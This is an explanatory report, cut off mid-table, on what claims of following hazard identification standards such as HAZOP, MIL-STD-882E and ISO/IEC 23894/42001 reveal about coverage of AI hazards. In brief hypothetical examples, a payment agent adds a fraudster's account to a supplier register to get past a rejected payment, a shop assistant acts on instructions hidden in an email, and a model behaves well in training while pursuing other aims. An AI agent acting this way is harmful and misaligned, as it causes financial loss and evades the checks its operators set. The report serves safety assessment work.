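# What compliance with hazard identification standards shows about the coverage of AI risks

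## Background: hazard identification standards and claims to have followed them

Hazard identification standards set out how an organisation should look for ways a system could cause harm. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the latest edition of a standard first published in 1969. Standards for artificial intelligence are newer. In February 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. AI developers have started to cite such standards to customers and regulators. A typical claim would be "our hazards were identified in accordance with ISO/IEC 23894".

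A developer who claims to have followed a hazard identification standard may mean that the search was diligent, with suitable people using a recognised method and recording what they found. The developer may also mean that the search succeeded, so that the system's hazards are now on a list. The wording doesn't settle which is meant, and the difference is large for anyone who has to rely on the claim.

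Real announcements have the same ambiguity. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and called it independent validation of a "comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". "Comprehensive" describes the framework, but a hurried reader may apply it to the risks. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that in November 2025 it completed a follow-up audit for the same standard "with no findings". To an auditor, that means no reportable departures from the standard, but a safety engineer could take it to mean that nobody found anything dangerous. Palindrome Technologies, a certification firm, makes a much stronger claim, which an audit of a management system can't support. In a press release carried by the broadcaster WBOC, the firm promises that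 companies it certifies can "mathematically and procedurally demonstrate that their AI systems are ethical, transparent, and unbiased".

Claims to have followed hazard identification standards will probably become more common, because regulators are pointing developers towards these documents. The *Risk management guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, names ISO/IEC 23894 and a European draft standard as the basis for managing AI risk.

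### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. Hazard identification is the part of risk management in which people find and record hazards, before anyone judges how likely or severe the harm would be.

A couple expecting a visit from their two-year-old grandchild go through their flat with a printed safety checklist. They write down the stairs, the sockets, the bleach under the sink and six other things, but miss the button batteries in the kitchen drawer, which can badly burn a child's throat. The batteries are the hazard, a child alone next to the open drawer is what safety standards call a hazardous situation, and the burn is the harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

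Diligence means having searched with the care, competence and method that one could reasonably expect, whatever the result, and the couple did this. Conformance means having done what a standard sets out, and is usually called compliance when the requirement is a law. If the checklist had no line about batteries, the couple conformed to it fully.

Coverage is the share of the real hazards that the analysis has recorded, with severe hazards counting for more. As a formula:

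coverage = total weight of the recorded hazards ÷ total weight of all the real hazards

Suppose the flat has ten hazards. Nine have a weight of 1 each, and the batteries, which are much worse, have a weight of 6. The couple found all the hazards except the batteries, so their coverage is 9/15, or 60%. People will disagree about how to choose the weights, but without them a long list of trivial hazards would look like a good analysis.

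The same thing happens with AI. For example, a shop might give its customers a language model assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. The team holds three workshops with engineers and support staff, and records wrong answers, rude answers and leaks of other customers' data as hazards. Nobody records that the assistant may act on instructions hidden in text it processes, such as a line in a forwarded email ordering a full refund. The minutes would show an outsider that the workshops were diligent, but not that coverage is lower than the team believes.

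A developer's file can document diligence by recording who attended the analysis, what method they used, and how long they spent on each part of the design. Coverage is the share of all hazards that the analysis identified. An assessor can't determine it from the file, because the total includes hazards nobody has thought of, but can estimate it, for instance by having a separate team repeat the analysis or by waiting for incidents.

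Coverage also depends on which harms a standard counts. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person affected never notices it. A recruitment tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men would have a serious hazard under the European definition and arguably none under the military one.

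Some AI safety research considers only the most severe harms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to an influential framework that deals only with catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They note that a known hazard, such as a badly specified goal, may cause small harms in one setting and enormous ones in another. They ask whether it counts as a hazard only once the expected damage passes the threshold, and who decides. A claim about coverage is hard to check if it doesn't state which kinds of harm were considered, because readers with different harms in mind may judge the same list differently.

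### Why a missed hazard costs more than a misjudged one

Risk management follows a fixed order, though teams sometimes return to earlier steps. In the Department of Defense version, a team documents its approach, identifies the hazards, assesses the risk of each one, chooses measures to reduce it, applies them and checks that they work. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk, and the team keeps managing it for the rest of the system's life. Every step from the assessment onwards starts from an entry in the hazard record, so a hazard that nobody listed is not assessed, controlled or monitored.

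Errors in the later steps are easier to catch. If the team rates a grave hazard as trivial, a reviewer can read the entry and object. But a reviewer can notice a missing hazard only by thinking of it independently.

Suppose a hazard list covers 70% of the weighted danger, and the controls remove 90% of the danger from each listed hazard. Together they remove 63% of the weighted danger (0.7 × 0.9). Perfect controls would raise that to 70%, the maximum at this level of coverage. Raising coverage to 90% with the original controls would raise it to 81%.

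This is slightly too pessimistic, because some safeguards work against hazards that nobody foresaw, and identification continues after release. A daily cap on the refunds that the shop's assistant can issue limits the loss from hidden instructions, whether or not anyone listed them as a hazard. The Department of Defense text allows for accident reports and user feedback that "may reveal new hazards" once equipment is in service. By then, though, people are already exposed to the hazard, and in the worst case they learn of it only from an accident report.

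### What the standards address, and how firmly

What a claim of conformance to a standard can mean depends mostly on the standard's object (the thing it applies to) and on whether it contains requirements or guidance. An organisation must meet the requirements to conform, while guidance is only recommended. Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidance.

Some standards, called method standards, describe how to carry out an analysis. One example is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). In a HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a design, looking for departures from what the designers intended. Other standards, called management system standards, deal with how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews its work. One of these is ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry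 Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, running and improving an AI management system.

| Standard | Object | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61882 | A method: the HAZOP study | Guidance |
| IEC 31010 | Methods: the choice and use of risk assessment techniques | Guidance |
| MIL-STD-882E | A project: a US defence system, from design to disposal | Requirements, where a contract calls for them |
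| ISO/IEC 23894 | An organisation: how it manages risk from AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation: its AI management system | Requirements |
| prEN 18228 | A product: an AI system | Requirements and guidance, still in draft |

The opening claim looks weaker in light of its entry in the table. ISO/IEC 23894 addresses the organisation, whereas the claim is about the hazards of a system. The standard gives guidance rather than requirements, so an assessor will struggle to name anything the developer could have failed to do. It also uses the word "risk" in a sense that doesn't fit the claim well. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition, follows a general risk management standard, ISO 31000, in which "risk" means any deviation from an organisation's objectives, good or bad. According to a note in the text, other standards use the word only for bad outcomes,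 and the difference often causes confusion. A company could manage its AI risks in the ISO 31000 sense by focusing mostly on missed deadlines and lawsuits.

The draft standard prEN 18228 comes closest to covering what most readers of the claim want to know. It deals with the hazards of a particular AI system, and CEN-CENELEC expressly exclude risks to organisations. The draft went out for comment in May 2026 and can still change before its planned publication in March 2027. Following such a standard can also carry a presumption of conformity with EU law once the European Commission has accepted the standard and cited it officially.

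### Who makes the claim

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for this field, classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is performed by the developer. An internal audit by an outside consultant is also first-party, because the consultant works on the developer's behalf and under its control. A second-party check is performed by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party check is performed by a body that is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the product.

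Certification is a third party's statement, made after an audit, that a named object conforms to a standard. ISO and IEC do not issue such statements themselves (ISO, *Conformity assessment* web page; IEC 61882, foreword), so "ISO certified" always means certified by another body. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent. In February 2026, for example, DQS (2026) announced that the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited it to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The same board accredits Schellman Compliance, which certified Anthropic.

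The third-party check is the most independent of these, but it may not be the most reliable evidence of coverage. Independence guards against a developer judging its own work, but it doesn't change what the auditor checks. ISO/IEC define an audit as a process for determining how far an object fulfils "specified requirements", which someone must set before the audit begins. If the requirement is to have a process for identifying risks, the auditor reports on that process. Even a requirement to identify every hazard would not help much, because the auditor has no complete list to compare against.

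A customer with its own engineers may learn more. MIL-STD-882E gives the government access to the contractor's hazard records, so its staff can read the entries and ask why a hazard they know from an older aircraft is missing, though they may not do so. A buyer of an AI service who receives only a certificate cannot check the records in this way.

### Safety cases, and what AI changes

Claims of conformance often appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Several AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies.

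Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for an advanced AI model. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, they give two example hazardous events: the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or the model behaves well under training while pursuing other aims. Evidence of controls during development and after release then supports the claim that the developer has dealt with each event. The sketch is an illustration and is not meant to be complete. In a real safety case, however, the step from "we control each identified hazard" to "the system is safe" needs a further premise, that no serious hazard is missing from the list. A developer could naturally cite conformance to a standard in support of that premise, but whether this is enough depends on how strongly diligence in looking for hazards indicates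 that the serious ones have been found.

Hazard identification is harder for AI because developers discover some of what a model can do only after training it. A HAZOP team compares each part of a design with its intended behaviour, but no engineer designed the abilities a model learns in training, so there may be no intended behaviour to compare them with. Feakins and colleagues write that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers of the most advanced models should identify.

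## Check what IEC 61882, IEC 31010 and MIL-STD-882E demand

An assessor who reads "we carried out a HAZOP in accordance with IEC 61882" can first work out what the developer had to do to make that true. For any standard, the assessor needs to know what work it calls for, which records would prove that someone did the work, and what its publisher wrote about finding every hazard. The publishers promise much less than a reader of the claim might expect.

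### How a HAZOP runs

IEC 61882 (IEC, 2016) is an application guide for HAZOP studies and uses "should" for most of its advice. That advice becomes mandatory if a buyer writes the standard into a contract or a company writes it into its own procedures. Otherwise, the assessor has to ask the developer which recommendations the team adopted.

The method depends on design intent, the behaviour that the designers want or have specified. The team divides the system into parts and describes each part by its properties, such as the temperature in a pipe or the data passed between two programs. It then uses guide words to imagine departures from the intent, called deviations. From each credible deviation, the team works backwards to possible causes and forwards to consequences.

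Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, checks each against a purchase order and tells the bank to pay. It can pay up to £5,000 without a person's approval. The company decides to do a HAZOP, which IEC divides into definition, preparation, examination, and documentation with follow-up.

In the definition stage, a manager starts the study, appoints a leader and agrees the scope and objectives with them. If the scope covers only the agent, the team may never examine who can change the separate register that holds the suppliers' bank details.

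The manager also picks the team. In the standard's first edition (2001), IEC recommended at least four people and rarely more than seven, including a leader who isn't close to the design team, a recorder, a designer, someone who knows how the system will be used, and specialists as needed. The second edition has no such numbers, according to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from a process safety firm. Instead, the manager should make sure that the members are competent and together cover all the relevant areas of knowledge.

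The designer's job in the sessions is to explain how a deviation could happen and how the system would respond. An engineer can often work this out from the drawings for a chemical plant. With the payment agent, even the designer may not know what the model does with an odd invoice until someone tries one. A HAZOP is a discussion, so the team would need test results beforehand or time between sessions to get them.

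The leader does most of the preparation, which includes planning the sessions, proposing the guide words and collecting the design representation (the diagrams and descriptions that the team will examine). For the agent, this might be a data flow diagram, a list of the agent's permissions and the developer's standing instructions to the model. The IEC treats an accurate and complete design representation as a prerequisite. It also warns that most written statements of design intent cover only basic functions under normal conditions, so the team should add foreseeable abnormal conditions and misuse.

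During the examination, the leader picks a part and the team agrees what it is meant to do. The team takes one property, applies one guide word and asks whether the resulting deviation is credible. If it is, they look for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and the recorder writes down the result. IEC advises teams to record a hazard even when a safeguard already exists. The team then moves to the next guide word and continues until it has worked through every part.

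Follow-up starts with a report, which the study leader and a manager should sign. Each action needs a named person responsible for it, because the study leader doesn't usually have the authority to make anyone carry it out. If the actions change the design, the manager should consider bringing the team back to look for new hazards in it.

### The guide words and one worksheet row

IEC 61882 lists seven basic guide words and four about timing and order. The first two columns below follow the standard, and the third applies each word to the payment agent.

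| Guide word | Meaning | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| NO or NOT | None of the intent happens | It ignores a valid invoice |
| MORE | Too much | It pays £4,900 on an invoice for £490 |
| LESS | Too little | It pays £49 on the same invoice |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | It pays the invoice and also an old quotation attached to the email |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | It pays but doesn't mark the invoice as paid |
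| REVERSE | The logical opposite | It receives a credit note, which means that the supplier owes money, and pays the supplier |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | It pays a stranger |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | It pays a month before the due date |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | It pays after the due date |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | It pays before the warehouse confirms the delivery |
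| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | It pays after staff have cancelled the order |

The guide words are prompts, and the team has to decide what each one means for its own system. The 2001 edition of IEC 61882 gave sample interpretations for programmable electronic systems and marked REVERSE as "normally not relevant". That makes sense for a control signal, which has no obvious opposite, but a team that copied the sample table for a payment system would miss credit notes, which reverse payments.

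One completed row of the worksheet might look like this, turned on its side so that it fits the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Instruct the bank |
| Design intent | Pay each approved invoice once, in full, to the supplier's own account |
| Property | Receiving account |
| Guide word | OTHER THAN |
| Deviation | The money goes to an account that isn't the supplier's |
| Possible causes | The agent misreads the account number; a fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details |
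| Consequences | The company loses up to £5,000 per payment, and the supplier goes unpaid |
| Existing safeguards | The £5,000 limit; a monthly check of bank statements |
| Action | Make the payment software reject any account that isn't in the supplier register |
| Owner and date | Head of payments software, 1 March |

Both causes in this row are realistic, and the action deals with them. But the agent also handles messages from suppliers who have moved office, so it can edit the register. One afternoon the payment software rejects an invoice because the account is missing from the register. The agent adds the account, tries again and pays a fraudster.

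The team never thought of that cause, but no one could tell from the row, because every field has a sensible entry and the owner finished the action on time.

### What an auditor can check in the file

An auditor can check much of a HAZOP from the paperwork. The report should list the parts the team examined and give reasons for leaving any out, so the auditor can compare the list with the system diagram. It should also name the people at each session and give the revision number of every drawing they used. If the engineers gave the agent a new permission in May and the team worked from the April diagram, the auditor can spot the mismatch from the revision number. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition of IEC 61882 added the guide words, the properties and a marked-up copy of the design to the expected outputs. The auditor can also easily follow up on actions, because each has an owner.

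Before the sessions start, the team chooses how to record them, which affects how much an auditor can learn about them later. If the payment system has four parts with five properties each, eleven guide words give 220 combinations (4 × 5 × 11). With full recording, the file contains a result for all 220, including those where the team found nothing credible. With recording by exception, it contains only the problems and their actions. IEC notes that the shorter style doesn't document how thorough the study was. If a combination is missing from such a file, the team may have discussed and dismissed it, or may never have considered it. A buyer who intends to rely on the study should therefore ask for full recording in advance, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

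In many studies the leader removes some combinations before the first session to save time, and the 2016 edition describes this as the general practice. An auditor should ask for a list of the removed combinations. Primatech thinks the team should be free to suggest further interpretations. It adds that in the United States, where many chemical plants are legally required to do such analyses, regulators may issue citations if the team had no chance to suggest them.

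Even a full record proves only that the team asked all the questions. An entry of "no credible cause" may be a correct judgment, or it may mean that nobody present knew enough about payment fraud. An auditor could pick ten such entries and try to think of causes. This would be a useful test, but it goes beyond checking conformance, because the auditor would be doing a small hazard analysis and would need the knowledge to do it.

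The 2001 edition of IEC 61882 had a short clause on audits. It left the criteria to the company's own procedures and recommended a "thorough check of technical aspects". IEC dropped the clause in 2016. Primatech thinks that audit requirements arguably don't belong in an application guide, but that companies should certainly audit their studies. So if a developer says its HAZOP was audited against the current IEC 61882, the auditor must have taken the criteria from elsewhere, and the assessor should ask to see them.

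### What IEC writes about finding every hazard

The 2001 edition of IEC 61882 warns that, as with any hazard identification technique, "there can be no guarantee" that a HAZOP will identify all hazards. It concludes that a study of a complex system shouldn't depend entirely on HAZOP. Primatech lists several changes that IEC made to the same clause in 2016, but not the removal of this warning.

IEC did remove a different sentence, which stated that HAZOP studies generally seek to identify all hazards and operating problems. Primatech presumes IEC removed it because teams find it difficult to leave operating problems out of a study even when they want to. A developer can no longer cite that sentence as evidence that a HAZOP at least aims to be complete.

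Some wording in the current edition could still mislead a quick reader. IEC writes that the study leader has to ensure "comprehensive coverage of the system under study", which means that the team should examine the whole system. A team can do so and still miss a way for the money to reach a fraudster, as the payment example shows.

Elsewhere IEC says that, for results to be comprehensive, the properties have to cover all aspects of the design intent and the guide words have to cover all possible deviations. A team can't confirm that it has met this condition, and IEC itself describes the choice of properties as partly subjective. Meeting the condition also wouldn't be enough, because the team in the example had the right property, guide word and deviation but still missed a cause.

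Primatech lists a lack of guidance on how to identify causes among HAZOP's weaknesses, and the example fits this criticism well. The guide words produce deviations systematically, but the people present have to rely on their experience and imagination to find the causes.

HAZOP has two further limits that matter for AI agents. First, a team examines the parts of a system one at a time, although IEC warns that a serious hazard sometimes involves an interaction between several parts. For example, editing the register and paying invoices are each harmless as designed, but giving one agent both permissions is dangerous. A team can trace the effects of a deviation from part to part, but IEC noted in the first edition that "in practice this is frequently not done". In the second edition, IEC warns more mildly that the tracing may not cover every eventuality, and suggests a more rigorous analysis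 of events where a system is highly interlinked.

The other limit is the design representation, because a HAZOP team can consider only the parts that appear on it. Under the 2016 edition, the team partly covers activities that don't appear by applying extra guide words on topics such as access and maintenance, and by running through a checklist at the end as a "common sense check". This could help with the agent if the checklist included a question such as "What else can this program change?" It would help less with abilities that a model picked up in training and nobody has drawn on a diagram.

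An assessor should also look at the study's objectives. In 2016 IEC replaced "hazard" with "risk" in most of its description of the method, using "risk" in the broad ISO 31000 sense. A team studying the payment agent could therefore conform to the guide while filling forty rows with late payments and missed discounts and only one with fraud.

### What conforming to IEC 31010 could mean

HAZOP is only one of the methods in IEC's *Risk management* (2019), the current edition of IEC 31010. The standard helps people choose and apply techniques for assessing risk, and one annex describes 42 techniques or groups of techniques. Only five of these are listed under identifying risk: checklists, failure modes and effects analysis (in which a team asks how each component could fail and what would follow), HAZOP, scenario analysis, and a structured form of asking "what if?". Others are for gathering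 opinions, estimating probabilities, comparing options or presenting results.

A claim to have followed IEC 31010 is very hard to interpret because the techniques in its annex demand such different amounts of work. Two managers who spend an hour brainstorming risks and listing them in a spreadsheet have used two of the techniques, brainstorming and a risk register. A team that spends six weeks on a HAZOP and then builds fault trees for its worst findings has also used two. Both groups could truthfully write "risk assessment in accordance with IEC 31010".

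A more demanding reading would refer to the advice on how to carry out an assessment. IEC recommends that an organisation establish the purpose of the assessment and the decisions it will support. The organisation should define the scope, stating what it includes and excludes, and specify its assumptions and the types of consequence it will consider. It should also involve people with relevant knowledge and take human and organisational factors into account. Later clauses cover checking and reporting the results, and selecting techniques.

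An assessor could hold a developer to this version of the claim, because the developer should have a scope statement, a list of assumptions and a reason for the choice of technique on record. The payment company's scope statement might read "loss of money through wrong or fraudulent payments; excludes the supplier register". The assessor would learn more from that exclusion than from the claim of conformance.

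The choice of technique is probably the most useful thing to ask about. A developer using a checklist of known payment frauds would find the forged invoice quickly, but would miss the agent's habit of repairing the register unless somebody had already seen an agent do that. If a developer used only a checklist for a new kind of AI agent, the assessor should ask for a reason beyond the technique's inclusion in IEC 31010.

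IEC says its techniques are most useful in moderately complex situations where some information is available. For very novel or complex issues with little experience to draw on, it warns that conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful". People may then combine several techniques, but IEC expects this to give only a "partial understanding" of the risk. It also notes that risk cannot always be tabulated easily as a set of events, consequences and likelihoods.

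How much this weakens a claim about AI depends on the system. Much of what could go wrong with the payment agent is familiar, because accountants have long dealt with duplicate payments and forged invoices. A model that chooses its own way around an obstacle is less familiar. A fair assessor might accept a standard technique for the payment process and ask for something extra, such as adversarial testing, for the agent's behaviour. With the most capable general models, more of what could go wrong is unfamiliar, so IEC's caution applies to more of the search.

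### MIL-STD-882E binds as far as the contract goes

A defence contractor has less freedom once the government has put MIL-STD-882E in the contract. The Department of Defense standard divides its process into eight elements, from documenting the approach to managing risk over the system's whole life. Six of the eight explicitly call for documentation, so an assessor should have plenty of records to examine. The central record is the hazard tracking system, a database with an entry for each hazard. The elements don't specify which analysis to use to identify hazards. The standard covers that in separate task descriptions, which bind the contractor only if the contract names them. If the contract names the standard but no task, only Section 3 (the definitions) and Section 4 (the eight elements and the rules on software) are mandatory.

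The Department of Defense had removed the task descriptions from MIL-STD-882, but restored them in 2012 after requests from government and industry, and added new ones. Ten of the tasks, numbered 201 to 210, cover analysis. Four of these matter most for a claim that someone has looked for hazards. The examples below concern a self-driving truck that carries ammunition around a depot and uses machine learning to detect people.

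| Task | What the contractor does | Example for the depot truck |
|---|---|---|
| 201, preliminary hazard list | Lists potential hazards early, partly from experience with similar systems | The truck hits a worker; the load catches fire |
| 202, preliminary hazard analysis | Makes a first assessment of each risk and proposes measures | A bumper switch cuts the power on contact |
| 205, system hazard analysis | Examines the whole system, including the interfaces between its subsystems | After charging, the drive starts at once but the vision software needs ten seconds |
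| 208, functional hazard analysis | Asks what follows if a function fails or misbehaves | The software detects a person who isn't there, and the truck brakes so hard that the load shifts |

The other six cover system requirements, subsystems, operation and support, health, the environment, and systems that work together with other systems.

Suppose two firms build such trucks and both state that they followed MIL-STD-882E, but the first firm's contract names all four tasks in the table and the second's names none. The second firm still has to identify hazards, and good engineers might well find the ten-second gap anyway. But the government can't demand a system hazard analysis from that firm under Task 205. An assessor therefore has to read each firm's contract to know what it means by "followed".

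The Department of Defense promises no more completeness than IEC does. An earlier edition of its *Standard Practice for System Safety* said that the requirements, properly applied, should ensure the identification and understanding of "all known hazards". That excludes unknown hazards, which worry an assessor most. The current edition describes Sections 3 and 4 as the minimum for "an acceptable system safety effort". A contractor can meet this standard of diligence with a hazard list that turns out to have gaps.

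### How the Department grades software and accepts risk

Contractors rate each hazard by severity and probability and combine the two ratings in a risk assessment code. According to a conference briefing published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million, and the level below it is F, "eliminated". Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot bring a hazard down to level F. If the truck's record rates collisions as eliminated because depot staff wear bright vests, a reviewer can reject the entry at once.

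Engineers can rarely give a meaningful probability that a program will fail, so the Department of Defense instead grades software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment.

| Control category | The depot truck's software in this category |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It steers and brakes, and nothing else can intervene in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It steers and brakes, but an independent device or a person has time to stop the truck |
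| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, with independent backups for each defined hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | It gives a dispatcher safety-related information, and the dispatcher decides |
| 5. No safety impact | It prints the monthly mileage report |

The contractor then combines the category with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. Index 1 applies, for example, to autonomous software that could kill someone. At this level, the contractor must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and also do in-depth safety testing, while index 4 requires only safety testing.

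It is sensible to grade an AI system by the amount of control it has, because an assessor can see that a neural network steers a truck with no one able to intervene, even without understanding how the network works inside. The checks that follow from the grade suit AI less well. Reading a neural network's code shows a reviewer how it calculates, but not what it has learned, which is stored in millions or billions of numbers that no reviewer can read line by line.

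The grade also depends on the hazard list. If the team lists collisions but never thinks of the load shifting when the truck brakes for no reason, it might treat a false detection as a nuisance that only slows the truck down, and give the software behind it a low index. The programmers would then do less checking on a fault whose danger nobody foresaw. The third category has a similar weakness, because the backups are for hazardous conditions that someone has defined.

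After the contractor has reduced a risk, someone must accept what remains. The Pentagon defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The 2012 text refers to one Pentagon instruction to identify that authority, while a summary on AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety* page refers to the wider 5000 series of instructions. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept low and medium risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the acquisition executive of the military service accepts high ones. The users' representative must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

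A signature from such an official is good evidence that someone senior read the entry and took responsibility for it, but the official can sign only for entries that exist. If the shifting load isn't on the list, the depot's workers bear a risk that no one has accepted.

### Later editions and machine learning

The edition matters when a contract or a claim cites one of these standards by number. The Department of Defense issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023 and kept the rule about Sections 3 and 4. A claim that cites "MIL-STD-882E" without the change number may refer to the text from before or after Change 1. A Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), links the change to the Department's plan for reducing harm to civilians.

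The same briefing describes a working group that the Department set up in 2021 to decide the standard's future. The group could recommend revising the standard, adopting a civilian standard in its place, or replacing some of the material with references to civilian standards. Technical staff had found 62 gaps in the current text and ranked them by priority. If the group chose revision and the Department agreed, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in stages, with an 882G to follow. As of October 2024, DeLuca and Vega presented both versions as plans.

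None of the tasks in MIL-STD-882E is specific to machine learning. For software, the standard refers to a joint handbook on software safety and a NATO publication on software in munitions, and an AI component falls under the same general provisions as any other software. The Pentagon's chief AI office is in the working group, which suggests that a revision will address AI. Until then, a machine learning component that conforms has met rules written for software in general. The assessor should ask what further guidance on machine learning the contract required, if any. If it required none, conformity provides no evidence about how anyone searched for hazards in what the model had learned.

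### When each search ends

Nobody can know when a search has found every hazard, so each standard leads to a different practical stopping point.

| Standard | When the search ends | What the team can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61882 | The team has applied every relevant guide word to every property of every part | Causes that nobody thought of, and anything absent from the design representation |
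| IEC 31010 | The user decides, from the chosen technique and the scope | Anything outside the scope, or that the technique handles badly |
| MIL-STD-882E | At disposal; before that, officials accept the risks listed so far | Hazards not yet on the list when the officials sign |

HAZOP has the clearest rule for when to stop. In the flow charts in IEC 61882, the team stops once it has examined all the parts. An auditor can verify this, which is an advantage over a meeting that ends when people run out of ideas. The standard also recommends reviewing existing studies at regular intervals, so a HAZOP done before a major change to the model shouldn't count as finished.

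MIL-STD-882E has the most realistic time frame of the three, since it requires risk management for the life of the system. It is also the easiest to misread. "Our hazard analysis under 882E is complete" can only mean that the contractor has delivered the analyses due by a given point in the project.

None of these rules depends on how many new hazards the team is still finding. Suppose the payment company's team finds 30 hazards in its first seven sessions and nine more in the eighth, two of them serious. If the eighth session also covers the last of the team's 220 combinations, the study stops under IEC's flow chart, even though most people would suspect that the team would find more hazards in a ninth.

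It is therefore worth asking how many new hazards the team found in each session. If the team was still finding serious hazards in the last sessions, the assessor has good reason to doubt the coverage, however complete the file looks. A falling count is harder to interpret. It may mean that few hazards are left, that the team had moved on to simpler parts of the system, or that the team was tired. Tiredness is one reason IEC advises leaders to keep the sessions short.

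## Check what ISO/IEC 23894 demands and what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An assessor can see from a HAZOP report which system the team studied. Claims about ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are harder to tie to a particular system, because both standards deal with how an organisation manages AI. The assessor first has to find out whether the organisation's process included the system, and then what anyone did to look for its hazards.

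### How ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI

ISO/IEC 23894 has the same clauses in the same order as ISO 31000, the general standard it builds on. It adds advice where AI seemed to call for it, and elsewhere only refers the reader back to ISO 31000 (ISO, 2023).

ISO 31000 lists eight principles of risk management. One is that risk management should be "structured and comprehensive", which seems the most relevant to coverage, but ISO/IEC 23894 adds no AI advice to it. The stated benefit of following this principle is "consistent and comparable results", which a company can get even if its list of risks has the same gap every year.

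Some of the other principles include advice that could help a company find more hazards. ISO recommends talking to varied groups inside and outside the organisation, partly because they can point out risks in how the company collects and uses data. It also warns that past information about AI can be limited, and that contracts or intellectual property rights may stop a developer from tracking what customers do with its system. The developer should account for such restrictions in its risk process. An assessor can easily ask about them. If a developer can't see how customers use its model, its list of misuse hazards depends heavily on what the team could imagine.

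ISO also advises organisations to consider "previously unknown risks" as part of continual improvement. This advice makes sense only if an organisation's first list of risks is likely to be incomplete.

### Assets, risk sources, events and consequences

To identify risks under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation looks at its assets, the sources of risk to them, the events that could follow and the consequences. For the payment agent from the previous section, one line of reasoning might look like this:

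| Step | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Asset | The register of suppliers' bank details |
| Risk source | The agent has permission to edit the register |
| Event | The agent adds a fraudster's account so that a rejected payment will go through |
| Consequences | The company loses money, and the real supplier goes unpaid |

The HAZOP team in the earlier example missed this hazard because it considered payments but not the register. A team that starts by listing assets has a better chance of finding it, since anyone who writes down "supplier register" is likely to ask who can change it. But if nobody lists the register, nothing in the later steps will prompt the team to add it.

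*ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an article from the US standards institute ANSI, describes two aids for this work. Annex A of the standard lists AI-related objectives, and Annex B lists risk sources. The objectives include fairness, privacy, safety and security, so a team can ask what might prevent the system from meeting each one. ISO/IEC 42001 has similar lists in its Annex C. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) gives the risk source headings in that annex as complexity of environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning, system hardware, system life cycle and technology readiness.

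These headings are useful reminders but much coarser than HAZOP guide words. Even if a team applied all seven to each of the payment system's four parts, it would have 28 prompts, compared with 220 in the HAZOP. The agent's power to edit the register would come under "level of automation", along with nearly everything else the agent does unsupervised.

Annex C of ISO/IEC 23894 matches risk management steps to the stages of an AI system's life. The AI Standards Hub, a British standards initiative, considers it the most important tool in the standard. The annex could prompt a developer to look for hazards again after training, when the model may have unplanned abilities. But the annexes are informative, so an organisation can follow the standard without using them.

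ISO allows any organisation to customise the guidance. It also recommends that companies consider issuing statements about their commitment to AI risk management to increase stakeholders' confidence, so a company that publicises its use of the standard is following one of its recommendations.

At most, a claim to have followed ISO/IEC 23894 would mean that the developer can produce its list of assets, risk sources, events and consequences for the product, name the outsiders it consulted and show when it last added a risk. An assessor should ask for those records, because the claim adds almost nothing if the developer has none.

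### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on risk

An organisation can fail ISO/IEC 42001, because Clauses 4 to 10 contain requirements. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks these clauses into 159 audit questions, on subjects from leadership to internal audit. The work on hazards falls mainly under three pairs of clauses, whose titles appear in a comparison by the US standards agency NIST and a guide by the certifier Schellman.

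| Subject | Planning | Operation | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment | 6.1.2 | 8.2 | Sets up a process to identify and rate risks, then uses it |
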